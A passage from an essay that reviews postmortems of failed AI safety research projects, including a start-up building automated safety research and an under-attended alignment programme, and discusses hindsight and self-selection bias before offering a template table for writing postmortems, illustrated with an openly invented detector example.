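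Another project studied how a small network memorises random facts. Neel Nanda had told Boris that this subject was "cursed". The network stored about two bits per parameter, which Boris later learned was a standard result. In the third project, Boris improved the reconstruction of a new kind of sparse autoencoder by 10%, but stopped because the concepts it found didn't seem good enough to justify more time.

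The post gives technical findings, plausible reasons for the failures and links to notes and code. Another researcher could use it to avoid repeating the work. But it omits how long each project took and what result would have persuaded Boris to continue, so it is little help in judging whether he stopped at the right time.

Coordinal Research was a start-up that tried to build a platform for automated safety research. Its founder began the work after a MATS fellowship in 2024, raised $125,000 and parted with two co-founders. During the founder's final push in early 2026, the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a computing cost of about $30,000. But a friend who tried the platform couldn't work out how to use it.

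The founder was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April, a large funder turned down a $1 million budget. The founder writes frankly about money, exhaustion and trying to do three jobs at once, and also explains that AI companies kept releasing tools that replaced parts of the platform.

With so many causes, a reader can't tell which mattered most. The founder concludes that the benchmark results should have come six to ten months earlier, because they would have made fundraising easier. That may be true, but the funder declined when those results already existed, citing a lack of research experience.

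*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a failure of organisation. The programme invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment. It attracted 298 sign-ups, but it started two weeks late and only about 15 people took part.

The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Custom software for reviewing applications used up several days, and the research guides took far longer than expected. Next time, the organiser plans to promise feedback to only 50 people, review applications by hand and allow at least three months for preparation.

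These lessons are useful for anyone running a similar programme, but the account doesn't establish that the delay caused most of the drop-out. Many of the people who signed up might never have attended even without the delay. The account also doesn't cover what the 15 participants produced, so it provides no evidence about the research they were meant to do.

### Why postmortems can mislead

Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Coordinal's founder ignored doubts about a co-founder that later seemed justified, and now advises others to trust their instincts. To test this advice, we would need to know how often founders had similar doubts about partnerships that went well. Notes made during a project, such as Redwood's early posts about its injury classifier, are better evidence of what people could have known at the time.

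Self-selection affects which failures people hear about. Boris chose only projects that "still have something to say". One commenter pointed out that most failed projects never produce code and a write-up, and wanted to read about ones that had failed earlier. People who have left the field also have less reason to write about why they left. Boris had joined MATS by the time he replied to comments, and the organiser of the failed programme had recruited new colleagues through it.

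Concern for reputation affects what people include in these accounts. The same commenter looked for an obvious blunder in Boris's post and found none, which made it less useful to newcomers, who keep making the same mistakes. Coordinal's founder showed the account to both former co-founders before posting it and said little about why they had parted. This was considerate, but the account leaves out details of what may have been a major cause.

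After readers objected to the word "failed", Boris called the next post *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025). The new title is less harsh on inconclusive work, but it makes the post harder to find for people searching for failed projects.

Funders could reduce self-selection by asking every project, successful or not, for a one-page report. They would also need to make clear that an honest account of a failure won't count against the next application. Otherwise researchers would have a strong reason to leave out their worst decisions.

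### What to include in a postmortem

A team that kept notes can write a useful postmortem in an afternoon. The table shows what the two researchers with the planted-flaw detector might write, including a few invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the team expected, copied from notes made at the start | "We gave the detector a 40% chance of catching at least 80% of the flawed programs by 30 June." |
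| What it tried, with code and data | "One type of detector on one model. Both are in the linked folder." |
| The result and the baseline | "It caught 71%. A second model that read the programs caught 72%." |
| How good the test was | "We trained the detector once and did not check that it could find a planted signal." |
| What the project used up | "Two people for six weeks." |
| When doubts began and what the team did about them | "The score stopped improving in week four. We spent the last two weeks on tuning." |
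| Why it failed, and how sure the team is | "We don't know. A bug or poor tuning could explain the score." |
| What the result does not rule out | "Other detectors, or the same one on a larger model." |
| What others can reuse | "The flawed programs, as a test set." |
| What would justify another attempt | "A detector that finds weak planted signals reliably." |
| What the account leaves out, and who checked it | "Nothing important. A colleague outside the project compared it with our notes." |

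If the project failed for organisational reasons, the team should also say whether its idea got a fair test. A reader could otherwise take a late start or a dispute between founders as evidence against the research itself.
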